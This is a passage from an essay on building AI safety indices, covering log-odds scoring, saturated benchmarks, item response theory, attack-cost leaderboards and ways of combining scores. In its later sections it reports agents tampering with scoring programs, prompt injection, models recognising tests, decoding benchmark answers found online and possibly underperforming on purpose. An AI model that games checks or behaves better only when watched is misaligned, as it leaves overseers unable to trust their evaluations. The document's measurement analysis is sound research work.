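Engineers know this as counting nines, because 99% gives 2 and 99.9% gives 3. The alternative is log-odds, which uses the ratio of successes to failures. With p as the share of successes,

L = log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Harmful requests refused | Failures per 1,000 | Log score | Log-odds |
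|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 0.004 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 900 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The log score and log-odds agree closely near the top of the scale but differ at the bottom. The log score barely changes when a model improves from 1% to 10%, while log-odds stretches both ends equally. Log-odds is also the natural scale for the Rasch model from the first section, where the logarithm of a model's odds of passing an item equals the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Log-odds is the better choice for an index that has to cover very unsafe models as well as very safe ones.

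Whether a tenfold reduction should always count the same depends on how the harm comes about. If every harmful answer does a similar amount of damage, the plain percentage is the right scale. Out of a million harmful requests, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90,000 harmful answers and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 9,000, but the log score changes by the same amount in both cases.

A logarithmic scale better reflects the risk from a determined attacker who needs only one success. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against a model that fails 1% of the time, and about a 10% chance against one that fails 0.1% of the time. A logarithmic scale is therefore better suited to measuring how often a model helps with biological weapons than how often it uses rude language, though the time or money needed to break a model's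 safeguards would be a more direct measure of how hard the attack is.

Most readers don't know what 2.7 on a log scale means, and many will assume that 3 is only slightly better than 2. Publishing the failure rate next to the score, such as "1 failure in 1,000 requests", helps, and for a single test the rate might replace the logarithm.

Noise is the more serious drawback. On a test of 1,000 requests, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will fail once on average. By chance it will often fail twice, for a log score of 2.7, or three times, for a log score of 2.5. In 37% of runs it won't fail at all, and its log score will be infinite. On the percentage scale, all of these results lie between 99.7 and 100.

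A common way to avoid infinite scores is to add half a failure and half a success to every result. But then a model with no failures scores 2.9 in base-10 log-odds on a test of 400 requests and 3.9 on a test of 4,000. A publisher could therefore raise an unchanged model's score by a point just by enlarging the test. Publishers should keep the number of requests constant or report a range.

Changing the scale also adds no evidence. With 1,000 requests per model, the difference between 99% and 99.9% is about 2.7 standard errors on the percentage scale and about 2.2 on the log scale. The figures differ because the usual approximation for the log scale is poor when there is only one failure. The log scale makes the difference easier to see, but a larger or harder test is needed to make it more certain.

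Letter grades put cases in order but don't show how far apart they are, and no formula can fix this. The Future of Life Institute converts its experts' grades into numbers and averages them, which treats equal gaps between the numbers as equal differences in safety. Domínguez-Torreiro warns against this kind of inference for scales that only rank cases. Going from F to D may take far more work than going from B to A, or far less. An average of such grades can still be a useful summary, but a gain of 0.3 at the bottom may not be the same improvement as a gain of 0.3 at the top.

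### Scales without a top

If ceilings cause so much trouble, a publisher might prefer a scale that has none. Earthquake magnitudes show why this isn't always enough.

Charles Richter published the first earthquake magnitude scale in 1935. It uses the logarithm of how far the needle of a standard seismograph swings, corrected for distance, so each increase of one means a swing ten times as large. The formula has no maximum value. A later version for distant earthquakes measured surface waves that repeat about every 20 seconds.

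In the very largest earthquakes, the fault breaks along hundreds of kilometres, and most of the additional energy goes into slower waves. The 20-second waves hardly grow, so magnitudes measured from them levelled off a little above 8. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the Chilean earthquake of 1960 were both measured at about 8.3, although the Chilean one was vastly larger.

In the late 1970s the seismologists Hiroo Kanamori and Thomas Hanks introduced moment magnitude, which measures the size of the rupture itself:

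M₀ = μ × A × D

M_w = ⅔ log₁₀ M₀ − 6.07

Here μ is the stiffness of the rock, A the area of the fault that slipped and D the average distance it slipped. M₀ is the seismic moment, in newton metres. On this scale the San Francisco earthquake is 7.9 and the Chilean earthquake 9.5, so the Chilean earthquake had about 250 times the moment. Kanamori and Hanks chose the constants so that medium-sized earthquakes kept roughly their old values, which made the new scale easier to connect to the old one.

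The older earthquake scale had no upper limit, but the waves it measured stopped growing once earthquakes were large enough. An AI index could have the same problem if it used the log-odds of refusals on a set of direct requests. The score has no upper limit in theory, but once models refuse every request on the list, it would no longer register further improvement. Like the seismologists, the publisher would need to measure something that keeps increasing as models improve.

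The Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale is open-ended in a different way. It sorts storms into five categories by sustained wind speed, and category 5 covers everything from 157 miles per hour upwards. Hurricane Patricia reached 215 miles per hour in 2015, which gave it almost twice the wind pressure of a storm that barely qualifies for category 5, but the scale puts both in that category.

In 2024 the climate scientists Michael Wehner and James Kossin explored a hypothetical category 6 that would begin at 192 miles per hour. Five storms had already passed that speed, all since 2013. Wehner and Kossin presented the idea mainly to make people aware of growing risks in a warming climate.

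The usual objection to adding a category 6 to the hurricane scale is that category 5 already means catastrophic damage, so people in a storm's path would not act any differently. A higher category might even draw attention away from flooding, which kills more people than wind does. Both sides have a point. Residents need to know whether the danger is great enough to leave, and five categories are enough for that. Researchers studying whether storms are getting stronger need more detail, but they can get it from the published wind speeds. An AI index with a few broad grades can likewise serve both the public and researchers if it also publishes the underlying measurements.

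### AILuminate's grades

One AI benchmark did leave its top grade free from the start. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the first full version of a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The official test sends a model 12,000 requests in 12 categories of hazard, and a group of other AI models judges which answers break the rules. The grade depends on the percentage that do:

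| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers break the rules |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's rate |

To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two results.

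MLCommons set the "Excellent" grade beyond the reach of the systems of the time to encourage progress. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. None got "Excellent", four got "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". This left room at the top of the scale, while the other grades still separated the systems to some extent.

The weakness is that the scale mixes a fixed threshold with moving ones. MLCommons expects the reference system to improve over time, which raises the standard for the middle grades. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers and another model does so in 1%, which earns that model a "Very Good". If the reference rate later falls to 0.5%, the same model drops to "Fair" without any change in its answers. This may be a sensible way to show buyers how a model compares with its competitors,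 but it makes the grade unsuitable for tracking one model, or the whole industry, over several years.

The thresholds for the top two grades will also become the same if small open models become safe enough. Once the reference rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold for "Very Good", which is half the reference rate, will be 0.1%, the same as for "Excellent". If the reference rate falls to 0.1%, "Very Good" would require 0.05% and be harder to earn than "Excellent". A model that only matches the reference system would then qualify as "Excellent", and MLCommons would have to set a new top grade.

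Measurement error may limit the top grade even earlier. "Excellent" allows at most 12 rule-breaking answers out of 12,000, or one out of 1,000 in a single hazard category. MLCommons tuned its judging models to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they also flag many harmless ones. A perfectly safe model would lose the grade if the judging models wrongly flagged 13 of its answers. False alarms partly cancel out in the middle grades, which compare a model with a reference system whose rate they also raise, but not in the top grade, which has a fixed threshold of 0.1%.

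A publisher that wants a top grade that no current system reaches should run the test on answers that people have already confirmed to be safe. If those answers don't earn the top grade, the space above today's best model can't be used to show improvement.

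## Choosing tests that still separate models when failures are rare

Extending a scale upwards doesn't help if the safest models never fail the test behind it. The publisher needs questions that those models sometimes fail, or enough attempts to measure a very small failure rate. Harder questions usually need far fewer attempts, and item response theory explains why.

### Matching questions to the models

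Educational testers use item response theory to analyse an exam question by question instead of only adding up the marks. Its simplest version is the Rasch model from the first section, p = σ(θ − z), in which the chance p of a pass depends only on the difference between the tested model's ability θ and the question's difficulty z. In a safety test, a difficult question is one that even fairly safe models sometimes fail. Adding an attack (an attempt to get around the model's safeguards) usually makes a harmful request more difficult in this sense.

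Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4, so that the second is safer:

| Difficulty of the question | Model with ability 3 passes | Model with ability 4 passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |

At a difficulty of −2, both models almost always pass, so the question hardly separates them. At a difficulty of 3, which equals the first model's ability, the gap between their chances of passing is 55 times as large.

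Statisticians call the amount that one answer adds to an estimate its information. In the Rasch model it is p(1 − p), and the standard error of a model's ability follows from the sum over all questions:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(Σ p(1 − p))

A question provides the most information, 0.25, when the model passes it half the time. At a pass rate of 99%, the information falls to 0.0099, so it takes about 25 such questions to match one that the model passes half the time. At 99.9%, it takes about 250. Questions that the model nearly always passes provide little information because their results are easy to predict.

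When a model passes each of 400 questions 99.9% of the time, the standard error of its estimated ability is 1.6. The abilities behind pass rates of 99% and 99.9% are only 2.3 apart, so the test can't reliably separate them. The same questions might rank weaker models very well.

A publisher can plot the difficulty of its questions and the ability of the models on the same scale. If the safest models are above the hardest questions, the test needs harder ones. The publisher can also test adaptively, giving each model harder questions when it passes and easier ones when it fails. This avoids spending hundreds of attempts on questions whose results are easy to predict.

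A question that every model passes has no finite difficulty estimate, and a model that passes every question has no finite ability estimate. Estimating difficulties also takes results from many models, more than an index covering nine companies has.

A good statistical fit doesn't make a test informative at the top of its scale. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted the Rasch model to 80% of the responses to HarmBench and used it to predict the rest. Given one safe and one unsafe response from the held-out part, the model gave the safe one a higher predicted chance of being safe about 92% of the time. The figure was about 90% for XSTest, whose 450 prompts mix harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. Yet the lab marks both tests as saturated on their respective pages.

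The Rasch model also assumes that one ability explains all the results, which is only roughly true of safety. A harder test may reorder the models because it measures a different skill.

### How many attempts a rare failure needs

A model that never fails a test may still have a failure rate well above zero. If its true rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

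(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 300 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Comparing two models takes even more. The usual standard is a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none (its significance level). For failure rates f₁ and f₂, each model then needs roughly

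n = 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

In each row below, one model fails twice as often as the other:

| Failure rates | Attempts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
| 0.3% and 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 0.03% and 0.06% | 78,000 |

How well a test separates two models here depends on the number of failures. In each of the last three rows, the safer model fails about 23 times and the other about 47 times. A publisher can therefore keep testing each model until it has failed, say, 25 times. The standard error is then about a fifth of the measured failure rate (1/√25), however small that rate is. But a very safe model may exhaust the budget before it reaches that number.

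Harder requests can separate models with far fewer attempts. If two models refuse 99% and 99.9% of direct requests, it takes about 1,060 attempts each to tell them apart. Suppose an attack raises the difficulty of every request by 5.75 units on the Rasch scale. The models would then refuse 24% and 76%, and about a dozen attempts each would be enough. Real attacks don't affect all models equally, so the reduction is rarely this neat, but it can be very large.

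All of these figures assume independent attempts, and repeating a question doesn't give a fully independent one. If each question is run m times and results on the same question have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 scenarios, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 125 runs provide about as much information as 42 independent runs. If a model always behaves the same way in the same scenario, they provide only as much as 25, and seeing no failures would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 11% across scenarios of that kind.

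### Gray Swan's private tests and public competitions

Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks for the Frontier Hazard Tracker and keeps the questions private so they don't end up in training data. By early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Some benchmarks have version numbers, and a public changelog records new results and corrections.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had failure rates of 1.4% and 2.3% on chemical weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 5.7%. By the formula above, separating Astra from Neon takes about 290 independent attempts per model, but separating the two OpenAI models takes about 3,500. Readers who want to compare the leading models therefore need to know how many attempts each rate is based on, which matters less to readers who only want to avoid the weakest models.

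The ranking on the tracker's cheating test quickly becomes uncertain as scores approach zero. The test measures how often an AI agent takes a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a cheating rate of 0.8%. An agent would get that score if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

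Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the model from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, but models that scored around 4% could easily swap ranks if the test were repeated. More runs of the same scenarios would help to a limited extent, but new scenarios in which the best models fail more often would help more.

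Faisal also noted that the ranking looks quite different for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this measure, although they cheated more than OpenAI's. Replacing a saturated cheating test with a harder injection test would therefore change the ranking without showing whether any model had become less likely to cheat.

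Gray Swan runs public competitions to find attacks that still work, and pays the winners. In its competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Among the 24 models in the published ranking, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If the messages were spread evenly, each model faced about 219,000 of them, and even a 0.3% failure rate would mean more than 600 failures. That is a large number, but the failures are far from independent, because only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded and someone who finds a weakness will presumably reuse it. An interval based on the number of participants would be wider and would reflect the uncertainty better.

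Competition results are also hard to compare over time. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the new format offered $300,000 in prize money. A larger prize may attract better attackers, which would raise the break rate for a model that hasn't changed. Entering the same old model in every competition would show how much the attackers have improved. An open-weight model is best for this because its developer can't alter or withdraw the organiser's copy.

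Outsiders can't check whether private questions are fair. Faisal reported that the company pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It would be sensible to give an outside auditor access to the questions.

### FAR.AI's price of breaking a safeguard

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tested 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a large pool and 500 that experts put together.

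| Model (July 2026) | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

A harder test can separate the two weaker models with far fewer attacks. Random attacks succeed against them 6.3% and 1.8% of the time, and telling such rates apart would take about 300 attacks per model. Expert attacks succeed 77% and 46% of the time, so about 35 per model would be enough. Timm and colleagues also found that expert attacks did best in the same areas as random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the harder test seems to measure much the same weakness.

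*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that, for the two stronger models, the $14,000 cost is a lower limit on what an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal attack this way, if one exists.

If testing one attack costs c dollars and a share r of attacks are universal, finding a universal attack costs c/r on average. If n attacks all fail, r is at most 3/n by the rule of three, so the average cost is at least cn/3. At a hypothetical $5 per attack, this lower limit is about $1,670 after 1,000 failed attacks and about $3,330 after 2,000. FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate each other.

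So the lower limit doubles when the tester doubles its budget, even if the model stays the same. A publisher should therefore record such a result as "more than $14,000", together with the number of attacks tried, and follow a few rules when using it:

- It shouldn't rank two models that both held, even if their lower limits differ.
- It shouldn't treat the limit as a cost when averaging. A median works as long as more than half of the models have a measured cost.
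- If a model goes from "more than $14,000" to $20,000 in the next edition, it may have improved or got worse. A fall to $5,000 does show that it became easier to break, though the reason may be a better set of attacks.

The 75% threshold also hides some differences. A model has no universal attacks whether the best attack works on it 70% of the time or no attack ever works. Timm and colleagues also publish average success rates, which readers should check for models with no universal attacks.

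Cost leaves more headroom than a percentage because it has no upper limit. But the top of this leaderboard was already saturated at launch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models that FAR.AI tested from the same two developers, also had no universal attacks, so the count can't show whether their successors are safer. The first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues plan to include later. Adding them should restore some headroom, but the new costs won't be comparable with the old ones unless FAR.AI also runs the old attacks.

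### Artificial Analysis's balance between refusing and answering

Gray Swan's misuse tests and FAR.AI's leaderboard count only harmful answers, whereas the Artificial Analysis Safety Index also counts how many harmless requests a model answers. These harmless requests involve the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model that refuses every request that mentions a dangerous chemical would lose points on the harmless half.

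Four of its five sets of requests come from public tests. The firm wrote the fifth to see whether refusals hold up under common attacks, and the safest models will probably differ most on this set. The firm tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety filters. This fairly represents what a determined attacker would face, but it means the scores compare complete products with bare models.

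Averaging a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless ones can obscure rare failures. With hypothetical weights of 0.7 on refusals and 0.3 on answers, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 93.3. A model with 95% on both scores 95.0, although it answers five times as many harmful requests. The second model may well be the better choice for a customer-service chatbot, but it is clearly worse when the risk is biological weapons.

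Scale Labs' leaderboard for FORTRESS, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis adapted, ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and shows in parentheses how often they refuse harmless requests. Readers can then see whether a model that produces less harmful content also refuses more harmless requests.

Public tests may also soon stop separating models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Decision Index, which scores models built for making decisions, it dropped the safety test WildGuardTest because it was highly saturated. It also raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% to guard against gaming. The Safety Index, launched three weeks later, will probably need similar changes soon.

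### When developers' tests could no longer rule out a risk

AI developers also test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and on these tests a high score is worrying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says these tests typically cover help with weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research.

Many of these tests use tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones. If a model can't do the easier tasks, the developer can rule out the danger, but once it can, the developer can't tell from the test whether it can also do the dangerous ones.

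Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. One of its thresholds was whether a model could take over the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Benchmark scores below a certain level would have been enough to rule this out, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the capabilities and safety report released with the model, acknowledged that the model had roughly reached that level. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that it could do the whole job.

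That is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, they could all have agreed while about 17% of the staff disagreed. Some of them also thought the model might cross the threshold with powerful enough supporting software. In one automated test, an experimental setup of this kind more than doubled the model's performance, so the result depended heavily on how the testers ran the model.

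Anthropic didn't want compliance with its safety policy to depend on such judgements. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, as if the model had crossed the threshold. In such a report, Anthropic can assume the model has the capability and examine what it is inclined to do and which safeguards would stop it.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card, reports that Opus 4.6 also solved nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, when it had 30 tries at each. It quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression." Another cybersecurity test, CyberGym, still had some room to measure improvement, since the model solved only 66% of its tasks in a single try.

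Harder tests showed differences between models again. By September 2026 Anthropic was using newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. But according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), larger security benchmarks use so much computing power that their cost is becoming prohibitive, and some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

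*Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new version of Anthropic's safety policy from February 2026. The new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, with regular reports covering all of the company's models.

A comparison with an earlier model can replace a test score. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic had already rated Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk of harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions).

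This saves a lot of testing, but the new rating is only as reliable as the old one. By September Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. An index that uses developers' ratings should record which earlier model each comparison relies on, so that its maintainers can recheck every dependent rating when the earlier model's rating changes.

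### What a failure rate near zero can mean

A very low failure rate has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. The model may be safe, the test may be too easy, the developer may have trained the model on the test or something close to it, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

A safe model's failure rate should stay low when testers write new questions, use stronger attacks and make the test look like ordinary use. No single check can show that a model is safe, and evidence from real use matters too. Incidents outside the test are a strong reason to doubt a low measured failure rate, as they were in Anthropic's reassessment.

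The saturation index shows that the leaders' scores are close together but doesn't show why. To find out whether the test is too easy, the publisher can run it on a model that is known to be unsafe. Developers often have one, because they make "helpful-only" versions, which lack safeguards, to test capabilities. If that version also has a failure rate near zero, the test can't detect the absence of safeguards. If it fails often, the test can detect that absence but may still be too easy to separate the safest models, in which case the publisher needs harder questions or stronger attacks.

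A model trained to the test does better on the published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. To check for this, the publisher should write both sets together and choose at random which questions to release, since otherwise the private ones may be harder. It can also test models on reworded versions of old questions. Artificial Analysis does something similar in part of its Decision Index, using 120 questions with reordered options, swapped labels and negated wording to see whether a model's answers stay consistent. When failures are very rare, though, these comparisons need thousands of questions, so it is better to make them on the hardest part of the test.

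Test recognition is the hardest to deal with, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass any number of new questions. Some models can clearly tell when they are being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Recognition raised the score on that benchmark, which tested skill at finding information, but it could lower the failure rate on a safety test.

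A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of its runs and always behaves safely in those, while it fails at a rate g in the others. The measured rate is

f = (1 − r) × g

If the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests and never fails in those, a measured failure rate of 0.3% means a rate of 3% in the rest. Similarly, if it passes all 300 runs, only 30 of those passes came from runs it didn't recognise, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. These are worst-case figures, since a model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour.

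Testers can estimate r by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and then compare failure rates in runs with and without such remarks. They can also build tests from real tasks, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Because developers have access to the model's internal workings, they can also suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 when it repeated several of its behavioural tests. If failures become more common when these signals are suppressed, the original tests probably underestimated the failure rate, although the suppression may also disturb the model in other ways.

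In dangerous-capability tests, a model might deliberately do badly. Anthropic had another AI model look for signs of this in 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts. Even if such a sample contained no signs, the rule of three means they could still be present in up to 0.3% of transcripts, and a model may underperform without revealing it in writing. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model would do this without ever mentioning it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that nobody should rely on models continuing to mention it, since they could stop just when the danger becomes serious.

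## Combining indicators so that movement at one end still shows

A harder test helps an index only if its results still affect the overall score. That depends on the weights and the averaging rule, and weights often affect the score differently than publishers intend.

### Stated weight and actual influence

Suppose an index gives equal weight to two indicators, how often a company's models refuse harmful requests and how well the company has prepared for emergencies:

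| Company | Refusals | Preparation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 30 | 64.5 |
| B | 97 | 60 | 78.5 |
| C | 98 | 45 | 71.5 |

The final order is B, C, A, the same as the order on preparation and the reverse of the order on refusals. Refusals carry half the official weight but don't affect the ranking, because the companies differ by at most two points on refusals and by up to 30 on preparation. A would overtake B only if the publisher put more than 93.75% of the weight on refusals.

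A weight in an average works as an exchange rate. With equal weights, a company can make up for one lost point on refusals with one extra point on preparation. How much an indicator contributes to the differences between companies is a separate matter. It depends on the spread of its scores, as in the goalpost examples, and also on their correlation with the other scores. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure that contribution with what they call the main effect:

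Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

Here y is the overall score, xᵢ is the score on indicator i, V is the variance, and E[y | xᵢ] is the average overall score among cases with the same xᵢ. Sᵢ is the share of the variance in the overall score that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were fixed. When the relationship between xᵢ and y is linear, Sᵢ equals their squared correlation.

The paper's example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the result and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the other two, but its formula gives 1/9.) Giving all three the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has a main effect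 of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. An AI index with two overlapping refusal tests and one independent security test would have the same imbalance.

The main effect needs care when an index covers few companies. In the table above it equals 1 for both indicators, because the refusal scores happen to run exactly opposite to the preparation scores. An older measure, the effective weight, keeps the sign:

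εᵢ = cov(y, wᵢxᵢ) / V(y)

It gives −7% for refusals and 107% for preparation. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the main effect because a negative number can't be a share of variance. For nine companies, though, the minus sign is a useful warning that an indicator runs counter to the final ranking.

In published indices, a component's stated weight often differs greatly from its influence. Paruolo and colleagues found that two of the five components in the Sustainable Society Index had the same weight, but one had a main effect of roughly two thirds and the other less than a tenth. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet all four indicators had about the same influence because they were strongly correlated. In most of the indices Paruolo and colleagues studied, no set of positive weights would have given the components their stated importance.

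The Health Index from the UK's Office for National Statistics combines 58 indicators for 149 areas of England into three equally weighted domains: Healthy People, Healthy Lives and Healthy Places. In *Assessments and developments in constructing a National Health Index for policy making*, Freni-Sterrantino, Prescott and colleagues (2022) searched for weights that would make the three domains equally influential, and found that Healthy Places would have needed more than four times the weight of Healthy Lives.

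I would be a mistake to fix a saturated indicator this way.

Raising the weight on refusals to 95% would put A first because of a two-point lead that may be due to chance. A harder refusal test is a better remedy. The saturated test can stay in the index to flag large declines, since A's mean would still drop by 30 points if its refusal score fell from 99 to 39. Publishing each indicator's actual influence next to its stated weight would show readers which indicators determine the current ranking.

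### Four rules for combining scores

Take a company with six equally weighted domains, scored on the 0-to-4.3 scale that the AI Safety Index uses for letter grades. It has 3.0 in five domains and 0.5 in the sixth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by six. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the sixth root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₆)^(1/6)

The minimum rule uses the lowest domain score as the overall score. A minimum requirement, in the form used here, caps the overall score at 1.0 while any domain is below 1.0.

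| Rule | Overall score | Change if the weak domain rises to 1.0 | Change if one strong domain rises to 3.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.58 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Geometric mean | 2.23 | +0.27 | +0.06 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean with minimum requirement | 1.00 | +1.67 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, half a point counts the same wherever the company gains it. With the geometric mean, a small gain counts in inverse proportion to the domain's score, so it counts six times as much at 0.5 as at 3.0. Under the minimum rule, only the weakest domain counts. Under the minimum requirement, raising a domain's score from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 more than doubles the overall score.

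The geometric mean therefore shows movement near the bottom, until a score reaches zero. A single zero makes the total zero, and the company could then rise from 1.0 to 4.0 in its other five domains without changing that total. Two companies with one zero each would tie, however different their other scores were.

Adding a small constant to every score before taking the geometric mean, and subtracting it afterwards, keeps a single zero from making the overall score zero, but the result then depends on the constant. For a company with five scores of 3.0 and one of 0, adding 1 gives an overall score of 2.17, adding 0.1 gives 1.65 and adding 0.01 gives 1.15. For letter grades, there is no reason to prefer one of these constants, because scoring an F as zero is only a convention. The geometric mean suits scales on which zero means "none". A publisher that uses it for grades should fix the constant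 in advance and publish the arithmetic mean as well.

The geometric mean of the scores hardly helps at the top of the scale, where it is almost equal to the ordinary average. For scores of 97, 98 and 99, both round to 98.0. A publisher can make movement there visible by taking the geometric mean of the failure rates instead, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithmic scores described earlier. If a model fails 1% of the time on one test and 10% on another, the geometric mean is 3.2%. Cutting the 1% to 0.1% lowers it to 1%, whereas the ordinary average of the two pass rates rises only from 94.5% to 94.95%. But cutting the 10% to 1% also lowers the geometric mean to 1%, so this method gives as much credit for improving the strong area as for improving the weak one.

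A publisher can also make an index partly geometric by accident. The ONS had taken logarithms of 18 Health Index indicators to reduce extreme values and then averaged all 58 indicators, and averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking a geometric mean. Freni-Sterrantino and colleagues mostly replaced the logarithms with winsorising, which pulls extreme values in to a chosen limit. With the same raw data, Barking and Dagenham rose 49 places out of 149 and Shropshire fell 51. They recommend winsorising because it keeps the average easy to interpret. But it also puts a ceiling and a floor on the data before anyone calculates a score, which is a serious drawback for an index meant to show change among the best or worst cases.

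### Whether strength in one area may offset weakness in another

Statisticians call a rule compensatory if gains in one domain can cancel losses in another, as they can in an arithmetic average. People disagree about whether a safety index should use such a rule, partly because they disagree about whether being safer in one domain makes up for being less safe in another.

The best case for offsetting starts with limited safety budgets. If a company can prevent more harm by improving its monitoring than by improving its model's refusals, it should do so, and an average rewards that choice. An average also rewards progress in every domain, while the minimum rule rewards only improvements to the worst score. The minimum rule also exaggerates measurement error. If a company is equally good in six domains and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, its lowest score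 will be about 0.38 too low on average. Splitting the same evidence into more domains would lower that score further.

The argument against letting high scores offset low ones is that strength in one area doesn't help people harmed by a weakness in another. If a company's model helps users make a pathogen, an excellent report on energy use doesn't make the company less dangerous. Attackers also look for the weakest point, so the worst score may predict harm better than the average. Offsetting also gives companies an incentive to collect easy points where they are already good and leave expensive problems unfixed.

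I think much of this disagreement goes away once the publisher asks how the domains combine to cause or prevent harm.

 

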